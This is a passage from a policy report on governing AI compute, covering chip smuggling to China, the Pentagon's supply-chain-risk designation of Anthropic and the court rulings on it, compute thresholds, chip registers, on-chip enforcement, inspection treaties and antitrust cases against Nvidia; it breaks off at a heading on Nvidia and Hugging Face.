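Four years of earlier controls had not stopped Chinese developers from catching up. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described a shrinking gap between the two countries' models. Chips may matter less than American officials believe, or Chinese developers may have got enough of them by renting and smuggling. The November rule tests the second explanation because it closes much of the rental route.

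#### Smuggling

SemiAnalysis estimates that China has obtained restricted Nvidia chips that would draw more than 1.5 gigawatts in total. If they were all H100s, that would be about 1 million chips, at 1,453 watts each including their share of other equipment. If they were all GB200s, they would have the computing power of about 1.8 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, which is an earlier date, but the two ranges overlap.

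The public evidence comes from customs records. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of that gap has innocent causes. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where they were first shipped, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may export. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. Servers that reach China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000–450,000 each on average, which is far too much for ordinary servers.

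They estimate that these statistics show at least $11 billion of trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 220,000 chips, which would draw roughly 0.3 to 0.5 gigawatts. The customs data can therefore support perhaps a third of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate. Some of the rest may have arrived in earlier years, but SemiAnalysis relies partly on private sources that outsiders can't check.

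Black-market prices also suggest that smuggling is expensive but continues anyway. Downing reports that a rack of B300 chips reached $2.8 million. According to Stan, US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Nanos and colleagues point out a large gap in the controls that involves no smuggling. Chinese companies are still allowed to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

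#### Substitutes

Chinese developers can also use Huawei's chips, and the Chinese government has encouraged them to. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. The Chinese government, like the US government, was deciding what private companies could buy. But Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia, so it can't soon replace the chips that Chinese companies rent or smuggle.

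Better model design can also substitute for chips. Z.AI says that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion. If that holds in practice, the model would need much less memory and arithmetic for the same work. But American developers can use similar methods, and they have far more chips.

### The defence bill and China's draft controls

Congress may tighten the American controls further. As of 3 December, it was considering stricter rules on AI chips in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Lawmakers often attach other measures to this bill because Congress passes one every year. They had not settled the chip provisions, and the headline suggests that much depended on Trump's approval.

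On 16 October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get a simpler procedure. Until the list is final, companies must register before exporting the listed technologies, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

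A single project could need approval from both the American and Chinese governments. Suppose a Chinese developer wants to run a restricted model on 2,000 H100s in Malaysia. The data centre would need an American licence for the chips, and the developer would need a Chinese licence for the model. Either government could stop the project, although neither owns the chips and both companies may want the deal.

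### The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic

Export controls mainly affect foreign customers. But in early 2026 the US government tried to punish an American developer in a way that could have deprived it of its chips.

In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept the new wording. It refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

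On 27 February Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the announcement would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which rented nearly all its chips from such companies.

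The law gave Hegseth much less power than that. His formal decision of 3 March relied on two procurement statutes, which let the department keep a risky product out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Neither statute covers what a contractor sells to the excluded company for other purposes. On this narrower reading, Amazon could not use Claude in a Pentagon project but could still rent chips to Anthropic.

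The suppliers took the narrower reading. Microsoft, Google and Amazon said in early March that they would keep offering Claude to customers outside defence work. Google also bought more Anthropic shares that month, and in May SpaceX, another large military contractor, rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The suppliers had strong financial reasons to stay and a good legal argument for it, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would do if a law clearly forbade them to serve a developer.

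Anthropic challenged the two legal grounds in separate courts, with opposite results. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims under the first statute. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company with an "empty invocation of national security" (quoted in CCIA, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

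On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the second statute, a 2018 supply-chain security law. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

The judges in Washington disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intentions. The 2018 law lists acts such as sabotage, extracting data and "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a system. Anthropic argued that Congress was targeting hostile states and other saboteurs. The majority held that the law covers a company's actions whatever its motives, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to stop it from doing military tasks. Judge Henderson dissented, objecting that this reading makes a supplier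 a risk merely for openly enforcing the limits in its contract.

That reading could affect chip owners, because the 2018 law covers cloud services as well as software. If a cloud company's terms forbade some military use, the Pentagon could make the same argument against it. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, calls the ruling a potential tool of coercion. Its members would benefit from a narrower law, but its account of the judges' reasoning matches the dissent's.

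On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample, though, and the judges who agreed to hear them may view this one differently.

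### Permits for data centres

Local authorities and grid operators have a simpler kind of control, because an owner can't use its chips without a building and electricity. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. When it resumed, the government held a competition to choose who could build, and in 2023 it gave about 80 megawatts to four bidders, including Microsoft and a group that involved TikTok's owner, ByteDance. That would run only about 55,000 H100s, even if all of it went to computing equipment. In Ireland, the grid operator has largely refused new data centres around Dublin since about 2022 because it lacks the capacity to supply them.

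In the United States, states, counties and towns make most of these decisions, and some have paused new projects. A California ruling on a 330-megawatt data centre challenged how such projects define their power, water use and environmental impact, according to Compute Forecast's *California’s 330 MW Fight Questions Compute’s Breakneck Expansion*.

AI data centers sometimes start running chips before they have all their permits. Elon Musk's xAI ran gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis for months without an air permit, arguing that temporary turbines did not need one. By the time the county health department approved 15 permanent turbines in July 2025, xAI had already trained a version of Grok there.

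When a local government refuses a permit for a data center, the project usually moves elsewhere, because many places want the tax revenue. Permit decisions depend on noise, water and electricity. A county council has no good way to judge what a company will train, and it would have trouble defending a refusal on that basis.

### Does private ownership limit the state's power?

One argument for private ownership is that it keeps the most capable AI out of the government's sole control. The Anthropic dispute supports this to some extent. The director of a state laboratory who refused a minister's order could expect to lose the job. Anthropic refused the government, kept its chips, sued and won one of its two cases. It could do so partly because it had several suppliers with their own reasons to keep it as a customer.

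But OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's declaration. A company's refusal on principle limits the government only if the government can't buy something similar from a competitor, and it usually can when there are several frontier developers.

The opposing argument is that concentrated ownership makes state pressure easier, because officials have only a few companies to persuade. The November chip rule is good evidence for this. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, so when it reportedly stopped shipments, data centres in four countries lost their supply at almost the same time. If there had been fifty chip designers of similar size, BIS would have had to watch them all, and some would have sold anyway.

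Officials may not need a formal order to cut off a developer's compute. SpaceX will soon be able to end Anthropic's contracts at short notice without giving a reason, and it depends on the government for launches and licences. If an official privately asked SpaceX to drop Anthropic, courts would have no government decision to review unless somebody disclosed the request. There is no evidence that any official has done this. A developer with a single supplier would be much more exposed to such pressure than Anthropic, which could move some of its work to other clouds.

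The government also has a stronger law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other customers. President Biden based his 2023 reporting rules for large clusters on it, and the press reported in February that Hegseth had threatened to use it against Anthropic. If the government applied the act to a cloud company, the Pentagon could get chips that other developers had already rented. The five hyperscalers own so much of the world's AI compute that a few such orders could cover most of it.

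The number of independent owners seems to matter more than whether they are private. Anthropic withstood the Pentagon with the help of several large suppliers and a court that would hear its case. Chip buyers in Malaysia had one main source and could not vote in the country that controlled it. Private ownership will protect OpenAI and Anthropic less if they come to depend on fewer suppliers, or if their suppliers come to depend on more government contracts.

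Companies that resist the state also don't always serve the public's interest. The independence that let Anthropic refuse to help with mass surveillance would also let another company refuse a reasonable safety rule. Export controls are weakest where they depend on private companies reporting what their customers do, because a company may lose a valuable customer by reporting it.

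## Could rules on training be enforced through chips and data centres?

Export controls limit where chips can go. A government could also use chips and data centres to enforce limits on what companies train, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for months. No government has gone far in this direction. The EU asks for notice of large runs, and the most ambitious proposals, such as off-switches inside the chips, would take years to build.

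### Why start with the chips?

Sastry and colleagues set out the argument in 2024. The paper had 19 authors, five of them at OpenAI, who disagreed about which policies would be wise but agreed that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. They gave four reasons:

- **Detectability:** large clusters need a lot of space and electricity.
- **Excludability:** a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip.
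- **Quantifiability:** regulators can count chips and operations.
- **Concentration:** a few firms dominate the main steps of chip production.

A government could use these properties to learn who is developing what (visibility), to steer computing power towards some projects and away from others (allocation), and to stop people from breaking the rules (enforcement).

How detectable a training run is depends on its size. Under the assumptions of the first section's example, an H100 completes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so:

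**chips needed for 90 days = training FLOP ÷ (3.1 × 10^21)**

The table applies this to existing and proposed legal limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that proposes the two lowest. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt development of AI far more capable than people.

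| Training FLOP | What happens at this level | H100s for 90 days | Power if GB200s do the work | Rent at $2 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft treaty: monitoring starts | 3 | 3 kilowatts | $14,000 |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty: ban starts | 320 | 270 kilowatts | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 | EU: developer must notify | 3,200 | 2.7 megawatts | $14 million |
| 10^26 | California: SB 53 applies | 32,000 | 27 megawatts | $140 million |
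| 9.4 × 10^26 | GPT-6 Astra's estimated total | 300,000 | 250 megawatts | $1.3 billion |

Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000. A run like Astra's would therefore be hard to hide, and a government could probably find a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP might escape notice, especially if the developer spread it over a year on only 800 H100s. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve that number.

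The evidence on whether buyers can be kept from getting chips is mixed. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) wrote in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that the chips for advanced training "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously". But Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 suggests that buyers can acquire them quietly. In theory, that is enough for about twenty simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, though nobody has shown that the chips are in one place. Nvidia's reported halt to shipments in November 2026 shows that suppliers can still cut off new chips quickly.

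Compute is easy to count with the developer's records, but much harder to estimate from outside. Even the best outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, so a model that appears to have used 2 × 10^25 FLOP may have used anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU's threshold. The law also has to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

Supply-chain concentration has held up best. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML still dominate their steps of the chain, and Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that this may not last, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. A rule that relies on Nvidia's cooperation will weaken as other suppliers catch up.

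### What a compute threshold can and can't do

A reporting threshold is the least burdensome tool. The developer estimates a model's training FLOP and tells the regulator if the total is above the limit. The chip owner doesn't have to do anything unless the law also requires it to provide records. The state learns that a large model exists, or soon will, and can then ask about its safety.

Regulators use compute because they have no better measure before training. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that in advance. Compute, counted in FLOP, is a crude substitute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, needed less than 10^23 FLOP, so a threshold set for language models would miss a dangerous biological model trained with the same amount of compute.

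Thresholds also go out of date. According to Heim and colleagues, the EU's threshold covered three or four existing systems in March 2024, and no known model had reached 10^26 operations. Astra has since used more than nine times that. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly.

More efficient algorithms can make enforcement harder, because they reduce the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 32,000 H100s 90 days to train today could be matched in three years by one trained on about 1,200 in the same time. Heim and colleagues argue that a regulator can still find the most capable models by looking for the largest training runs, since the largest developers benefit from better algorithms too.

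That reply works if the main worry is whatever the newest models can do, but not if it is a fixed ability, such as giving useful help to someone making a biological weapon. Once a model with that ability exists, the compute needed to build another keeps falling. A regulator that raises its threshold to follow the frontier will miss later models with the same ability, while one that lowers it will have to supervise more and more harmless projects. To avoid this, the draft treaty would restrict research into better algorithms, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

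Developers can also improve a model without a large new training run. According to Ansari, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. A developer could also train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays under the limit. Lawmakers can close part of this gap by counting all the compute that went into the final model. California already counts later fine-tuning, and the draft treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of older models. But no regulator can add up the compute behind an open-weight model that thousands of strangers have modified.

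Inference is even harder to govern, because many models do better when they work on a problem for longer, and a training threshold doesn't count that compute. Ansari finds no complete proposal for governing it. But heavy inference requires many chips, so anyone who depends on it for a dangerous ability has to own or rent them.

### Registers and customer checks

With a chip register, the state would know where the compute is. The maker would give each chip an identity number, and owners would report each chip's location, sale and destruction. Under the draft treaty, governments would update their registers at least every 90 days, and nobody could move AI chips without 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that owners couldn't claim that working chips were broken and keep using them.

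The register would have to be nearly complete. If it missed 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, those 200,000 would be enough for six 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP. Registering new chips at the factory would be fairly simple, because few factories make them. Smugglers would not declare their chips, so finding all the existing ones would require sales records, searches and informants.

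A register also doesn't show what a chip is doing. Cloud companies know a little more, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and several co-authors, proposes using them as intermediaries. Under a know-your-customer rule, a cloud company would check who is renting a large number of chips, who owns that customer, and what the chips are for. It would also keep records, report large training runs, and cut off customers who break the law.

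Ansari describes a version that uses billing records without inspecting the customer's code or data. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. The cloud company could alert the regulator when a customer had used a tenth of that, about 7 million hours, and again as the total rose.

The cloud company would still have to distinguish training from other work. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. At that accuracy, most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms if undeclared training is rare. Suppose a cloud runs 1,000 large jobs, 20 of them undeclared training runs, and the software is wrong about 5% of each kind. It would flag 19 of the training runs and 49 of the other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works when customers try to disguise their training.

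A customer can also split a run among several clouds, as money launderers split deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit. The BLOOM run took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and Ansari cites an analysis by the research institute RAND showing that someone could in theory have declared it as 58 runs of 10^22 FLOP each. Clouds would have to share records to detect this. Sharing is easier to arrange when five hyperscalers own most of the compute, but they are competitors, and a shared record of customers' chip use would be commercially valuable to all of them.

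The biggest gap in customer checks is that they miss developers that train models on their own chips, such as Google, Meta and SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips, but governments already know who they are. Customer checks are therefore most useful against unknown or disguised customers, such as a shell company renting for a blacklisted developer. To cover the largest developers, a government would need to impose a duty on anyone who possesses a large cluster, as President Biden's 2023 order did.

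### Permission before a run

A licensing requirement would let the state refuse a training run instead of only being told about it. The developer would need approval for its plan before starting, and the chip owner would have to refuse to host a large run without a licence. The regulator would learn about models that might never reach the market, including experiments that the EU's notification rule may not cover.

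If the 16,000 H100s in the first section's example sat idle during a 30-day review, the rent would come to about $23 million, a third of the cost of the training run. A company with customers waiting could use the chips for inference in the meantime, but a start-up that had rented them only for training could not.

The harder problem is deciding what to refuse. A regulator would have a description of the data, results from smaller models and the developer's safety plan, but these don't reliably predict what the finished model will do. Officials would be blamed for approving a harmful model, while few people would notice if they blocked a useful one. A licensing office could therefore become too cautious, or it could approve everything if it depended on developers for expertise. Heim and colleagues would apply controls before training only for harms too large for anyone to compensate, which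 would exclude most current complaints about chatbots.

Sastry and colleagues also discuss sharing the decision among several parties. Each would hold a cryptographic key, and training would start only after all of them, or an agreed number, had signed. Some nuclear weapons have locks that work on a similar principle. Ansari considers the idea speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen if a key-holder doesn't respond.

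### Could the chips enforce the rules themselves?

Ansari sorts 20 ways of governing AI through hardware by how close they are to working. The table gives examples.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, electricity meters, physical inspections, cutting off a cloud customer, export controls |
| Needs engineering | Customer checks across clouds, chip registers, location checks by software |
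| Needs research | Counting operations inside the chip, proof of what a model was trained on, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Shared start keys, limits on networking built into each chip |

The methods that work now are mostly administrative. Those that could restrain an unwilling owner without an inspector on site are mostly unfinished.

Location checks are the closest to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a random question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the answer returns within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen would take at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, roughly 2,600 kilometres away. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the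 key or using another chip.

Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The H100 already has a secure area that could hold the key. The check would help against smuggling but would not reveal what the chip was being used to train.

On-chip metering would go further. In one design, thousands of small circuits on the chip each hold a usage allowance, which falls as the chip works. The regulator tops up the allowance by sending a signed licence. If it reaches zero, the circuits introduce errors and the chip stops working properly. Chips have room for these circuits. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion.

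Enforcing rules through chips depends on the chips' security, because the owner has them in its own building and can try to extract the secret key or disturb the circuit's voltage at the right moment. Ansari expects good engineering to stop most companies, which would find it cheaper to comply, but not a government with a specialist laboratory. Even that government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, though it would be more dangerous if it could insert a flaw at the factory. Ansari therefore argues for chips that show evidence of tampering, which inspectors could look for, instead of chips that nobody can break.

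Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to spread. If work started today, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful about a separate security processor attached to existing chips, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years.

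Chipmakers have reasons to resist such controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, replied publicly the following week that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors, and argued against adding any because hackers could exploit them. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to resist, since foreign buyers may turn to Huawei if Washington can switch off American chips.

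The security argument is strong against a remote off-switch, because someone who stole the master key could disable hospitals' and banks' computers as well as a rogue developer's. It is much weaker against a location check, which can't shut anything down. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install, so the company doesn't seem to regard location checks as unworkable. But smugglers won't choose to install it, so catching them would require compulsory checks, and the optional software doesn't show that those would work.

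A less intrusive idea is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe blocks of 128 chips with fast links inside each block and very slow links outside it. The text that customers send and receive would fit through the slow links, but the corrections that chips exchange during ordinary training would not. A data centre could then run finished models but not train large new ones. Methods for training across scattered sites weaken this idea, because the sites exchange data far less often. INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged data only once every 38 minutes.

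### Inspectors in the data centre

Inspectors can do much of what the unfinished hardware can't, using present technology to count chips, install cameras and check cables. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for sophisticated methods. The obstacle is persuading governments to let inspectors in, particularly those from a rival country.

The draft treaty shows how this might work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country.

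1. Within 120 days, each government would find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it under monitoring.
2. Large data centres would stay where they were. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger monitored site and use them remotely.
3. A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would show inspectors all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing.
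4. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The chips would remain private property. Owners could still rent them out to run existing models, but they would have much less freedom to decide what to train. Owning chips would matter far less than it does now, because a company with a million chips would face the same limit as one with a thousand.

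The treaty's limits on training are severe. Training Astra took about 940 times as much compute as the treaty would allow, and even Apertus, the Swiss public model, took about six times as much. Covenant-72B would have needed approval. The typical academic experiment on four GPUs would not be monitored unless the machines belonged to a larger cluster.

Scher and Thiergart suggest confirming that a declared data centre is obeying the rules by accounting for its chip-hours. The operator would log what every chip did, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. Under some proposals, the chips would regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, so that inspectors could re-run a short stretch of training and check whether it produced the same result.

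The operator would then have to account for enough chip-hours that the remainder would be too few for a forbidden run. Over 90 days, a site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million, so inspectors could rule one out after confirming how just over 68% of the site's chip-hours were used. To rule out a run of 10^25, they would have to confirm about 97%. At the treaty's limit of 10^24, they would have to confirm 99.7%, and ordinary record-keeping errors could exceed the chip-hours needed for the run.

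Small undeclared sites pose a similar problem. Twenty sites with 16 H100s each could perform 10^24 FLOP of training in 90 days, if training across sites is as efficient as training in one place. The chips would cost about $10 million. The treaty would forbid the owners to connect the sites, and its limit on memory at each site would make the training harder. But inspectors would probably learn of such a project from a whistleblower or a spy before they found the chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 2,000 such sites, which would be much harder to keep secret.

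Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't currently want this treaty. They argue that even a 10% risk of human extinction would justify its drawbacks, which include giving up America's technological lead and many benefits of better AI. A reader who thinks the risk is far smaller will find the treaty disproportionate, however well the inspections work. The treaty also depends on two rivals that each hold a veto, so either could block action against itself.

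### Does American oversight of superintelligence use compute?

Judging by what the government has published, rules on training probably could not be enforced through chips and data centres. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 sets up a classified test of models' abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their advanced hacking abilities, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Developers can volunteer a model for review for up to 30 days before its planned release to trusted partners. *New AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, says the order could mark a move away from the compute thresholds the federal government used before.

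On 30 September, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies' boards will review the auditors' reports independently, according to *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (The Hitavada, 2026). Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). None of the three articles mentions a compute threshold, a chip register or data centre inspections.

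The answer could change if the government published its rules. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The framework could therefore include a compute rule that has not been made public.

Unlike a compute threshold, a test of abilities can catch a small but dangerous model and pass a large harmless one. However, the model has to exist before it can be tested. Officials can delay its release, but by then the developer has the weights and may be using them internally. The government also depends on developers to submit their models. Reports from chip owners could alert it to a large undeclared training run, so compute rules and tests would work better together than either alone.

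### Secrets, incumbents and abuse of power

Any method that gives a regulator more information also gives it more secrets that could leak. A record of chip-hours could reveal that a developer had begun a major run, and training code could reveal how it planned to beat its competitors. The draft treaty would forbid inspectors to take data out of the building, but they could still remember what they saw. Secure hardware may eventually let a developer prove that it followed a rule without showing its code. Until then, the best protection is to collect less. Heim and colleagues would apply customer checks only to direct buyers of very large amounts of compute, which would exempt ordinary users of AI.

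Whether such rules would help large companies depends on how the rules are designed. A developer that spends less than $140 million on a run would usually stay below 10^26 FLOP, so a reporting rule at that level mostly burdens the richest developers. A licence is more likely to protect them, because they can afford lawyers and idle chips, and they know the officials. Secrecy makes this worse. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that smaller laboratories complain that they can't see the standards their larger competitors are already working with.

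Governments could also abuse their control of compute. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump has created a licensing system without authority from Congress and might use it against his enemies. The center opposes Trump politically, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives its fear some basis. Anthropic kept its chips during that dispute because its suppliers continued to work with it, but with a remote off-switch the government could have disabled the chips without the suppliers' cooperation.

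A register or a reporting rule carries less of this danger, because knowing where the chips are doesn't give officials the power to shut them down. Sharing control of an off-switch among several governments would also reduce the danger, but nobody has worked out how to do it.

Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing the limits regularly and building in legal safeguards. Heim and colleagues' examples include public consultation, judicial review and an independent inspector. The current American system lacks some of these. The framework is secret, and staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A developer that fails a classified test may have no way to show a court what the government got wrong. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill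 on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work in public.

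## Could competition law or a duty to serve limit the owners?

Competition law limits how companies gain and use market power. In the United States, a company may own a huge share of the world's AI chips and charge whatever customers will pay, if it gained that share without shutting out competitors. The EU can also punish a dominant company for excessive prices, but it seldom does.

### What competition law forbids

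Authorities can block a merger that would substantially reduce competition. The FTC sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, and Nvidia dropped the deal two months later.

Merger law has no effect on a company that grows by ordering more chips, and even the purchase of a large competitor might pass. When two firms merge, the HHI concentration index rises by twice the product of their percentage shares. Google owns about 25% of the world's AI compute and CoreWeave about 4.25%, so if Google bought CoreWeave, the index would rise by:

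**2 × 25 × 4.25 ≈ 210**

American agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. By Epoch AI's estimates, this merger would fall just short of both limits. The agencies could still define a narrower market, such as chips for rent, in which CoreWeave's share would be larger.

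Most of the other rules apply to companies that already dominate a market. A dominant supplier may break the law through exclusive dealing, which means getting customers to promise not to buy from its competitors. OpenAI made this kind of promise when it agreed to use almost only Nvidia equipment at the Ohio site, and its legality would depend on how much of the market such deals close to other chipmakers. The rules also cover tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another, such as GPUs with the same maker's network equipment. A cloud company could also favour its own models by giving them chips before a competitor's models.

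Nvidia, with 86% of AI chip sales, is an obvious candidate for these rules, but Google is not. EU courts presume dominance at a 50% market share, and American courts usually look for a higher one. Even a monopolist can generally choose its customers, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A developer that Amazon turned away would probably lose in court because it could try Google or Microsoft instead.

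Antitrust law can reach foreign chipmakers. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing memory prices and agreed to pay fines totaling $485 million. Akimitsu's claim that antitrust law cannot reach the most concentrated steps of the supply chain, because foreign companies or states control them, is therefore too strong. But although courts can punish price fixing, they can't create a competitor equivalent to ASML.

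### The cases so far

| Authority | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's sales methods, deals and stakes in other firms | Open since the Biden administration |
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq | Open, with no finding reported by September 2026 |
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face | Officials were asking questions in October 2026 |
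| France | Nvidia's conduct | Almost complete in July 2026 |
| European Commission | Whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should have extra duties under the Digital Markets Act | Opened in November 2025, with a target of 12 months |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Amazon's and Microsoft's position in cloud services | An inquiry group recommended a further investigation in July 2025, which could lead to binding rules |
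| China | Whether Nvidia broke the conditions of an earlier merger | Preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025; the White House said that November that China would end its cases against American chip companies |

Most of these cases concern the company that makes the chips, and the British and European ones deal with cloud services in general. None challenges the share of AI compute that the hyperscalers own.

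The oldest American investigation is partly about whether Nvidia pressured buyers (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). It was probably the antitrust matter among three Justice Department proceedings that Semafor listed in November as possibly involving Nvidia (Seyfferth, 2026). The French regulator said its own investigation of Nvidia was nearly finished (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). It also hosted a G7 summit on "key inputs" into AI on 4 December (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*).

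An investigation can change a company's behaviour before there is a ruling. The Datatech Times' *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals over antitrust fears* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped making revenue-share deals with AI clouds less than two months after launching them. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) says that Nvidia's financing of neoclouds exposed it to a lawsuit.

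The Groq case shows how slow the process can be. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, which designs inference chips, and hired Groq's founder and other executives. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the price at $17 billion, while Stan says $20 billion. Either is more than twice Groq's earlier valuation of about $7 billion, which is a high price for a non-exclusive licence. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose this form to avoid a merger review.

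Officials could fine Nvidia but probably won't undo its deal with Groq, according to the Wallstreetcn article *规避反垄断审查？英伟达被美司法部调查* (许, 2026). By late August 2026, Nvidia already had a Groq chip in full production.

#### Nvidia and Hugging Face

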